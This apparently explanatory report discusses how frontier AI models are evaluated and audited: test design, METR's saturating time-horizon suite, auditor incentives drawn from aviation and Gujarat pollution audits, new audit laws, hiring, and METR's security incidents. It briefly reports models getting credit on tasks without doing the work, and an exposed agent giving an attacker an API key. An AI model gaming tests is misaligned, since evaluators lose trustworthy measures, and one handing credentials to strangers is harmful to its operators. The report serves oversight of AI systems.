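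Adding reviewers can weaken that arrangement without ending it. For its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic published a review by its internal stress-testing team and also brought in METR. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has stricter formal requirements. Developers that sign it must document who is responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and that assessment must reach the board or an equivalent body. But the code lets each developer choose an in-house or outside team.

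Vaguely worded thresholds leave even more to the judge, because people who accept the same evidence can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November study alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the study's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

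The AI Security Institute runs evaluations to inform governments, and it also gives developers feedback, for example on attacks that got past a model's safeguards. In its account of its first year, it set a long-term goal of stating in advance which evaluation results would count as crossing a threshold. This would make it harder to redefine "dangerous" after an unwelcome result.

### Separating development, collection and judgement

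Apollo Research urged governments to fund their institutes well enough to hire people who can "develop, run, and judge evaluations". A team can combine a compliance function and a research group by giving these three jobs to different people. Researchers develop a test, and a second group runs it on a schedule and collects the evidence. A third group, whose members neither built the test nor worked on the product, decides what the evidence means.

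For a test of hacking ability, the researchers write a specification that fixes the tasks, the tools and prompts the model gets, the number of attempts, the scoring and the threshold for stronger safeguards. The collectors follow it at every release. They may restart a broken server, but they can't rewrite a task or leave out an inconvenient run. They record every departure from the specification and pass anything unexpected to the researchers, who can investigate it without delaying the routine result. The judges compare the result with the threshold and write down their reasons.

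The separation helps expose faults that a test's designers overlook, because people who write a task know what they meant by it and so find its ambiguities hard to see. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems, became a common measure of how well models write software. Reviewers later found that a significant number of the problems were unclear or impossible to solve, so scores on the original version had been misleading.

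Judging test results is also a separate job from running the tests. After testing o1-preview, Apollo Research struggled to turn its results into firm recommendations for OpenAI. The field lacked clear thresholds, the evidence could be hard to interpret, and the tests might not have brought out everything the model could do. Running the same tests more efficiently wouldn't have solved these problems.

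The average effort per use of a test depends on how many times it can be used. Suppose a test takes 52 person-weeks to build and 6 to run. The first use takes 58 person-weeks in total, and running the test accounts for about a tenth of that, in line with Apollo's estimate for evaluations in general. Over ten uses, the average falls to about 11 person-weeks per use. If newer models make the test obsolete after three uses, the average is about 23. A mixed team with short-lived tests will therefore spend most of its time on research, however efficient its collectors are.

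In practice the three jobs overlap. METR's reviewers have to decide during collection whether a model cheated, and a new model may need elicitation that nobody foresaw when writing the specification. Judges who didn't build a test may miss weaknesses that its designers know about, so the designers can list those weaknesses in the specification and answer the judges' questions. A team of three or four people is too small for separate groups, but its members can swap roles between tests so that nobody approves their own test. This gives less protection than full separation but requires no extra staff.

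### How METR's time-horizon suite ran out

The time-horizon test began as a research project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure, timed human experts on a range of tasks and found that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR then began running the test routinely on new models.

METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. If t is the time a human expert needs and h is the model's time horizon, the curve can be written as:

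P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. To estimate h, the testers need tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. If the model completes nearly all the longest tasks, the testers can rule out low values of h but not high ones.

METR's January revision was partly an attempt to avoid this. It raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The revision narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

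The improvement did not last long. In February METR tested Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the model's estimated horizon as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then about 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, when the suite had been in use for 14 weeks, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

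Another 28 weeks passed before METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks far longer than those in the old suite. Tasks like these are expensive to prepare. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of twenty such tasks would cost at least $480,000, not including the cost of writing them. METR would also have to find skilled people who could spare a month.

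A compliance function could have run the old suite all summer and recorded the test as complete each time. The scores could still have shown that a model had passed a threshold well below 16 hours, but not how far beyond 16 hours a model had gone, or whether one model above that level was better than another.

### Moving a test into routine use and back

A test is ready for routine use when different people, using different equipment, get the same result from it. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran the old tasks on both the old and new systems with five models. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old system. With the revised tasks, three models scored almost the same on both. If the set-up affects the result, the researchers should either specify a fixed set-up or keep working on the test.

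Current models should also fail a fair number of the test's tasks, so that it can register improvement. There should be evidence that the test represents the danger in question. The AI Security Institute points out that directly testing a model's ability to cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, so evaluators use safer substitutes and need experts to confirm that these are appropriate. Someone should have written down which result would lead to which action, since otherwise nobody will know how to use the scores.

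A test should go back to the researchers when its results are too uncertain for the decision they inform. A simple check is to remove each task in turn and recalculate the result. If dropping one task moves a model across the threshold, the test can't support the decision. A test should also go back when models can cheat on it. METR's January revision removed or rewrote some tasks because models could easily get credit without doing the work.

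Equal steps on a test's scale can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. He recommends reading time horizons together with plots of these irregularities, especially when a suite gains longer tasks. Collectors could produce these plots at every run.

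Scores may also stop predicting what models do in real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has already happened to time horizons. He cites data from inside OpenAI showing that the length of real tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The comparison is imperfect because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear scoring rules, while work inside a company is messier. Still, the gap gives a team that uses time horizons to predict AI's effect on real research reason to re-examine the test.

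Researchers can estimate when models will outgrow a suite. If horizons double every d days, a model with horizon h will reach a ceiling T after about d × log₂(T/h) days. In January METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. With a ceiling of 16 hours (960 minutes), the formula gives 141 days. METR posted its warning 140 days after adding Opus 4.5 to the chart. The match is partly luck, given how uncertain the estimates are, but even a rough forecast would have shown that models would outgrow the suite within months.

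Since a new suite can take months to build, work on the replacement has to start at about the time the current version comes into use. The team should also run both versions on the same models, so that it can connect the old results with the new. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in its old series, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

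## Dividing the checks among developers, private auditors and governments

Organisations, like individual people, can divide the work of developing a test, running it and judging the result. A government institute might write a biology test and leave a private firm to run it, or a developer might run its own test and send the results to an outside judge. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied how nine established auditing regimes divide this work and drew from them a three-step logic for advanced AI. Eight of the regimes are American: company accounts, financial securities, aircraft, medical software, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. Stein and colleagues use "audit" for tests of models as well as for checks on companies.

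### The three-step logic

To decide who should run a check, Stein and colleagues first consider how critical it is. A check is more critical when outsiders could suffer more harm, the risk is more uncertain, the company's claims are a greater burden to verify, or leaked information could do more damage. They used rough measures for each factor, such as the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft for uncertainty, and the invasiveness of inspections for the burden of verification. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, where checks are highly critical, public bodies take a large part in developing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the firms.

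The next step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the check, or could acquire them efficiently. This matters more when criticality is low. The answer also depends on how many audits are needed. There are too many kinds of radio device for a regulator to examine each one, but an industry with a few large companies may need few enough audits for officials to carry out themselves.

The last step is to match the check to one of four kinds of auditor. A developer's own team knows the product and already has access, but it serves the company's interests. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays can add staff quickly, but has a reason to be lenient if it wants the next contract. An auditor appointed by a public body has a reason to be careful because that body decides whether to reappoint it, but public tendering is inflexible. A public body itself can have legal powers and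 security clearances, but it struggles to change its staffing quickly. These categories are simplified, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

### A biology test, a security review and a governance review

A public body, or specialists it appoints, seems best placed to test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The harm could reach far beyond the developer's customers, and the field has no settled standard for the test. A detailed record of what the model got right could itself help an attacker. The work also requires biologists and machine-learning engineers to spend time with a version of the model that has no safeguards.

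The second step complicates matters, because a government institute may not employ enough biologists. Stein and colleagues suggest an integrated team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer. An organisation like SecureBio could write the tasks, while officials with security clearance run the most sensitive ones and judge the results. Multiple-choice biology questions are much less sensitive, and a tester can put them to the model through its ordinary interface, so a private firm could run them.

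Stein and colleagues thought public bodies might cope with the volume of critical tests because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, but those few can still release many models. Anthropic's pace in 2026 was about 15 launches a year, and five developers at that pace would produce about 75 a year. At that volume, a public body would have to reserve its biologists for major releases and for models that did unexpectedly well on a lighter test.

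A security review can be split between auditors. Much of it covers staff accounts, building access and unpatched software flaws, which security firms examine in other industries by established methods. A private firm accredited by a public body can do this part. Reviewing whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model's weights is more sensitive, because the report would list weaknesses that such a service could use, so this part suits people with security clearance.

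A governance review is the easiest of the three to give to a private auditor. The auditor uses documents and interviews to establish, for example, whether the right person approved a release after seeing the test results. Compliance auditors already have most of the skills, and a leak would embarrass the company more than it would endanger the public. The company's internal audit team could gather the records, and the outside firm could then sample them and reach its own conclusion.

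The first step of this reasoning is the weakest, because people disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on criticality and related conditions such as market concentration. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices each averaged 1.43. Advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7, between financial securities and power grids, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who doubts the more serious risks could therefore follow the same three steps and leave nearly everything to private auditors.

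The study also describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work. Following earlier research on governance, Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works when the auditor's characteristics fit the conditions of the industry. Nine cases can't confirm this, and the researchers note that politics and history also shaped the regimes. Their findings support using this logic to organise a decision, but they aren't evidence that a particular division of work will catch more dangers.

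### Delegation in US aviation

Aviation is one of the industries with the most public involvement, and Stein and colleagues put its public auditing staff at about 1,800. Even so, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, does not itself check every component and test, and US law allows it to delegate much of this work to manufacturers.

Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA authorises a unit inside the company to act on the agency's behalf. The company employs and manages the unit's members, who compare designs and test results with the FAA's regulations and sign their findings for the agency. The FAA supervises the unit and decides which findings to reserve for its own engineers.

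The arrangement saves a small regulator a lot of work. Around the time of the inquiries into the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff. Without the unit, the office would have needed many more engineers, or Boeing would have waited much longer for certification.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its final report in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the software activated unexpectedly, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten and judged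 the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the simulator result and did not report it to the agency.

The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in February 2021 that FAA engineers had not fully understood the software when they certified the aircraft, and that the programme's structure did not ensure that the company's unit was independent. By then, Congress had passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this role.

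Delegation was in use during decades in which American air travel became very safe, and these findings do not show that government engineers would have done better alone. But they show how delegation can fail. The FAA could keep the critical findings for itself only if it knew which ones were critical, and it depended on Boeing to tell it. A government AI institute that let a developer's staff run tests on its behalf would have the same difficulty. It would need enough people of its own to recognise a strange result, and a way for the developer's staff to report one without going through their managers.

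People who carry out checks on a government's behalf also need a definite standard to check against. Boeing's employees could compare a part with detailed regulations, but an AI tester often has to decide how much elicitation is enough. A government could sensibly delegate repeating a test with specified tasks, tools and scoring, or checking that customers receive the same model that the testers examined. It has less reason to delegate searching for new abilities or judging whether a model is safe to release.

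### The Gujarat experiment

A developer can also choose and pay an outside auditor to do some of the work. The best experimental evidence on this arrangement comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit yearly audits since 1996.

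The old system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Each audit team needed four members with suitable degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But each plant picked its auditor and paid for the audit. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

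The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them in a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
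- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Back-checks at a sample of the other plants showed that audits under the old system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance.

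Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of the particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

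The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) compared with plants under the old system. Capping a few extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

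Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot establish how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without back-checks, auditors could easily take the higher pay without reporting accurately, and back-checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients.

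### Paying for AI audits

The conflict of interest carries over to AI most directly. A developer that chooses its auditor can avoid strict ones, and auditors know this. Gujarat's auditors were qualified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their certificates, but many of them still filed false reports. An AI audit law that regulates auditors' credentials but lets developers choose and pay their auditors could have the same weakness.

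Research on credit ratings suggests the same. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of the same companies' ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

A low price is another warning sign. The experiment's fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, because the usual price did not cover the cost of the measurements. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels costs $1 million or more. An auditor that charges a small fraction of that may be planning to do less than it promises.

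Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two honest teams can get different scores from the same AI model because one wrote better prompts or used different software, as METR found when it changed testing systems. A back-check for AI would work best on things that should match, such as a rerun of a fixed automated test, the count of excluded attempts or the records behind a claim that the company followed its release procedure. Fully repeating one job in five would add about 48 person-weeks a year to the example workload of 20 jobs and 240 person-weeks. Repeating only the parts that should match would take much less time.

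Random assignment would also need changes for AI. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, all trained to do much the same work. AI has only a few dozen audit organisations worldwide, and they specialise, so a lottery might send a biology group to review computer security. A public body could instead keep a list for each speciality and assign auditors from it by lottery or rotation, though some lists might contain only two or three names.

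Paying auditors for accuracy requires someone who can check their findings soon afterwards. An engineering college could measure a plant's emissions within days, but no one can quickly confirm that a model would not have helped with a catastrophic attack. Paying auditors for finding problems would create a different bias, since they might exaggerate small ones.

Central payment would also leave developers in control of access. METR, for example, takes no fee for its reviews but still depends on companies' goodwill for access. To remove that dependence, a public body would have to guarantee both access and payment. Stein and colleagues recommend laws to guarantee access, and a mix of public money and industry fees to cover payment.

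Gujarat's plants had reason to take accurate reports seriously, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits. Honest AI audits would probably have less effect if no one could penalise the developer or delay a release.

Brundage and colleagues propose several less drastic protections: public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. They want a non-profit body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since a 2002 law. That law also shows how hard it is to change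 the market itself. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

### Audit duties in force and on the way

Illinois has gone furthest among American states by requiring a yearly independent audit. Its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but had not required such an audit.

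The duty begins on 1 January 2028. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The Act does not set a minimum time for the audit or require auditors to hold a licence.

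The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. It must provide all reasonably necessary materials, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This gives outsiders some chance to notice a lenient auditor, depending on how much the developer redacts.

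The auditor mainly checks whether the company has published a safety framework covering the required topics and followed it, and can complete the audit without testing a model. The company writes the framework itself, so a company that promises less may find the audit easier to pass.

The penalties may be too small to matter much to companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of any covered company's yearly revenue, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost. A company might still comply to protect its reputation.

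California has concentrated on the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official summary of a law that requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering. Auditors must pay a fee, supply information about themselves and sign a statement in each report that they followed the law. The public will be able to report misconduct. The summary mentions no competence test for auditors and no minimum time for an audit.

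The independence rules became looser as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and from auditing a company if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The looser rules may be more practical in a small field, since a year's ban would have excluded many of the people who understand frontier models. They also drop one of the protections that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

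The register may create little work on its own. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an early draft defined a covered audit as one that another state law requires an independent auditor to perform. Under that definition, demand would depend on later laws. California's other new law, SB 813, sets up a scheme for independent verification organisations from 1 January 2027, but developers can choose whether to use them. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it includes requirements for the organisations' expertise.

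Developers may sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluators, such as a doctorate or equivalent research or engineering experience in a relevant field. It also gives 20 working days as an indication of adequate time for most evaluations of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, and when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators but found none.

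In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The promise does not specify who would qualify or how long the work would last, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

| Measure | Legal force | Auditor's qualifications | Minimum time | Demand for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 2028 | General competence and experience with specialists in frontier-model safety | None | One compliance audit a year for each large developer |
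| California AB 1405 | Binding from 2029 | Registration and independence; no examination in the official summary | None in the official summary | Probably depends on audits that other laws require |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Examples of research, engineering or field experience | 20 working days, as an indication | Outside evaluations of models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
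| White House accord | Voluntary | Left open | Left open | An auditor or evaluator for each of six companies |

Illinois creates the most predictable demand for audits, but the demand is modest. If ten developers qualify and each audit takes 24 person-weeks, as much as the two organisational reviews in the example workload, the total would be 240 person-weeks a year. The example team spends that much on one developer. Most of the work would be on governance, which private auditors can learn from other industries. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise.

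Illinois does little to increase the supply of dangerous-capability tests, which Stein and colleagues consider the most critical checks. The EU Code could lead to more of these tests, because it concerns the models themselves and developers keep releasing new ones. But the Code lets developers go without outside evaluators when they can't find qualified ones, so a shortage of specialists would reduce the number of outside tests it requires.

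## Recruiting the team

Outside testing depends on specialists from several fields. An engineer who can run a model on thousands of tasks may not know how to question a manager about a release decision, and few accountants could judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

### Seven roles

| Role | The step that stalls without it | Where else people learn the skill |
|---|---|---|
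| Machine-learning engineer | Running the test: attempts crash, or the model can't use its tools | Software companies and AI developers |
| Elicitation specialist | Interpreting a low score: nobody can tell a weak model from a weak set-up | Almost only at evaluators and developers |
| Biology or cybersecurity expert | Writing the tasks and judging whether an answer would help an attacker | Laboratories, biosecurity groups, security-testing firms |
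| Security staff | Getting access: a developer has little reason to trust the team with an unreleased model | Any organisation that holds sensitive data |
| Statistician | Comparing the result with a threshold: nobody knows how uncertain the score is | Universities, medicine, official statistics |
| Interviewer with audit experience | Checking company practice: the team has the policies but doesn't know what staff do | Accounting, internal audit, accident investigation |
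| Report editor | Publishing: the text is unclear, or stuck in talks over what the developer may remove | Audit firms, government, journalism |

A small team doesn't need a full-time person for each role. Engineers work throughout an evaluation, but several projects can share a statistician and an editor. The statistician mainly helps with the design and analysis, and the editor is busiest in the last week or two. Security work, however, has to continue for as long as the team holds any of a developer's material.

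Elicitation is probably the scarcest of these skills. People learn it by working with the newest models, which few organisations have before release. There is no agreed standard for it, so employers have to watch candidates work and can't rely on a certificate. Biologists are easier to find, but the team needs ones who can also tell when a model's fluent answer leaves out a crucial step.

Accountants and internal auditors already know how to sample records, compare two people's accounts of the same decision and keep notes that another auditor can check. But they are used to a settled standard and will need help where AI has none. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, can attack a developer's safeguards with methods they use every day. Safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power know how to trace a fault through to an accident, which prepares them well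 to find the weak claim in a safety case.

Engineers can come from outside AI safety too. In March, METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer to look after systems that run many thousands of containers (isolated software environments) at once. It required at least eight years' experience with cloud computing, but listed familiarity with AI safety only as a bonus.

The value of a report editor may only become clear once a result is well known. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying METR's time-horizon chart and AI companies competing for higher scores on it. Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's report that people often misinterpreted the chart because its measures are complex. An editor can put a result's main limits next to the number people will quote, though this can't prevent misinterpretation.

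### METR's money and its vacancies

METR has published its pay, fundraising and hiring steps, so readers can check whether a shortage of money or people limits its work. On 14 August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. At about the same time, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider, in an interview relayed by Business Standard, that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers and that the problem was talent rather than money. The November row below comes from the staff list on METR's about page.

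| Date | Staff | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | | About $5 million sought for each of three lines of work in 2026 | METR |
| April 2026 | About 30 | | The Indian Express |
| Early August 2026 | About 35 | | Business Standard |
| Mid-August 2026 | | About $71 million committed over six months | METR |
| Late November 2026 | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides leaders and policy staff | | METR |

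The commitments were nearly five times the roughly $15 million that METR had sought for its main work in 2026. They would pay 35 people METR's highest advertised salary for about four years. METR could afford many more people than it had, though not as many as the full sum would cover, because it also has to pay for computing and for the human experts who attempt its tasks, and donors may spread their commitments over several years.

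The headcount grew much more slowly, by about five people between April and August. Both figures are round, but at that rate METR would need more than two years to double in size. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Barnes ideally wanted a team many times larger. She said METR had far more work than it could cover. Governments, companies and even religious groups had asked it for help.

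METR's list of updates for 2026 has summaries of pre-deployment evaluations for two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic alone launched thirteen models that year by early November. METR also did much other work, including several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It chose this work over testing every release, and a larger team might have made the same choice.

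Barnes's account deserves some weight because the head of a charity has little to gain by saying that it has enough money. Yet METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes strong interest from candidates. Both can be true if many people apply but few meet METR's standard, or if those few have offers from several employers. METR also limits its pool of candidates by asking technical staff to work from its office in Berkeley, California, three to five days a week, though its offer to sponsor visas widens that pool. A new team in another city might find good people who would not move to California.

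### Pay

In June 2026, METR was advertising base salaries of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff and was willing to pay exceptional researchers much more. The range for its infrastructure engineer was $285,548 to $428,581. Good support engineers cost nearly as much as researchers because any technology company can use them.

METR's salary range for technical staff works out to $6,200 to $10,900 per person-week, assuming 46 working weeks a year. At those rates, the 24 person-weeks needed to check a major release in the example workload would cost roughly $150,000 to $260,000 in base salaries. Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest audit looks reasonable once benefits, computing and management are added. Salaries for all 240 person-weeks in the example would cost $1.5 million to $2.6 million. A team outside the San Francisco area could probably pay less.

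METR's *Careers* page describes base salaries as competitive with those at top AI laboratories, but a developer can also offer shares, which a non-profit doesn't have. Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic recently had a very successful stock market flotation. A researcher with many unvested shares (promised but not yet handed over) could lose more by leaving than any evaluator's salary would make up.

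Public bodies, like charities, can't offer shares, and they usually have less freedom than a charity to raise one specialist's salary. They can offer legal authority and access to classified information about threats, which attract some people more than money. A public institute that can't match METR's salaries may do better to recruit biologists, investigators and security specialists from elsewhere in government than to try to hire engineers from AI developers.

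### Conflicts of interest, waiting periods and clearance

Conflict-of-interest rules affect both who can work on an audit and who can pay for it. When METR reports on a company, it discloses any conflict it can't remove. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, so it turns away some of the people who know its work best and have recently become rich. It raised $71 million anyway, which suggests a well-known evaluator can raise enough money despite the rule. A new team with no reputation might find that much harder.

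The usual difficulty with individual recruits is that they own shares in a developer and could lose a lot of money if a critical finding delayed a launch. The team can ask the recruit to sell, which is easier once the company is publicly traded, or keep the person away from audits of that company. Asking people to give up shares they haven't yet received is more expensive, and some good candidates will refuse.

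Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They prevent a person from auditing their own recent work, or going easy on a company that might soon hire them. They also make audit work less attractive, since a young researcher who joins an evaluator can't take a job at some developers for a while afterwards. California dropped a 12-month cooling-off rule from its auditor law before passing it.

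Security clearance can exclude people for reasons unrelated to their ability. Governments commonly reserve it for citizens or long-term residents, and vetting can take months. A team that recruits internationally, as METR does, may employ excellent people who could never work on a classified biology test. Private evaluators now face a similar problem. METR (2026) treats models under government access restrictions as sensitive material, which is available to only some of its researchers.

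These filters combine to shrink the pool of candidates. In an invented example, 100 people have the elicitation skills for an audit. A cooling-off rule excludes the 40 who work for the developer or left it within the past year. A third of the other 60 can't get clearance, which leaves 40. A quarter of those own shares they won't sell, and most of the remaining 30 already have jobs.

A team can rule out fewer people by applying each rule only to the work where it matters. Relaxing all the rules would bring back the conflicts they exist to prevent. A former employee of the developer could, for example, build tests for other companies to use, or audit a rival, while someone without ties judges the result. Only people doing the most sensitive tasks need clearance. Small teams will find this harder, because one absence can leave nobody eligible for a task.

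### METR's two security incidents

A team short of researchers takes a security risk if it fills every new post with another one, as an incident at METR in March 2026 shows. One of METR's researchers ran AI agents on a personal rented server and put a control panel for them on the internet behind a Google login. AI had written much of the panel's code, which contained a flaw that silently switched off the login check, so for several days anyone who found the address could get in.

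An attacker asked one of the agents for the API key, a code that lets software use an AI company's models, and added a way to return to the server later. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run publicly available models, spending about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. That is more than METR's highest advertised annual salary.

METR gives three reasons for missing the theft. Its evaluations use enormous amounts of computing and often produce odd error messages, so heavy use and errors looked normal. Not all users of its internal dashboard could see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a limit. And METR wasn't paying, so spending had no natural ceiling, and there was no way to set one on that key. None of these is a research problem, and someone whose job was to watch accounts might have asked after a day or two who was using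 so much.

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to reach unreleased models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. At the time, METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished results accessible through its public website. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it contained some sensitive data by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

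METR believes that nobody stole sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultant, Calif, confirmed the findings on the March theft. METR showed its account to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor changes to the wording. Readers are relying largely on METR's own description, though it had little reason to invent such embarrassing details.

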